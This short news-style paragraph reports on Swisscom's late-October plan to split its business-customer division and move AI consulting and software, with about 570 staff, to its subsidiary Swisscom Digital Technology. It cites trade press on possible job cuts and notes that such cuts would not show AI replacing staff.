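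In late October, Swisscom announced that it would split its business-customer division and move AI consulting and software to its subsidiary Swisscom Digital Technology, as Inside IT's *Aufspaltung der Firmenkundensparte von Swisscom* (2026) reports. About 570 employees will move with them, and the number of job losses was still open in early November, according to IT Reseller's *Swisscom spaltet B2B-Sparte und formt KI-Beratungsunternehmen*. Netzwoche considers cuts likely. AI is a service that the subsidiary sells, so any cuts could come from merging or splitting teams and would not show that AI had taken over the work of Swisscom's own staff.
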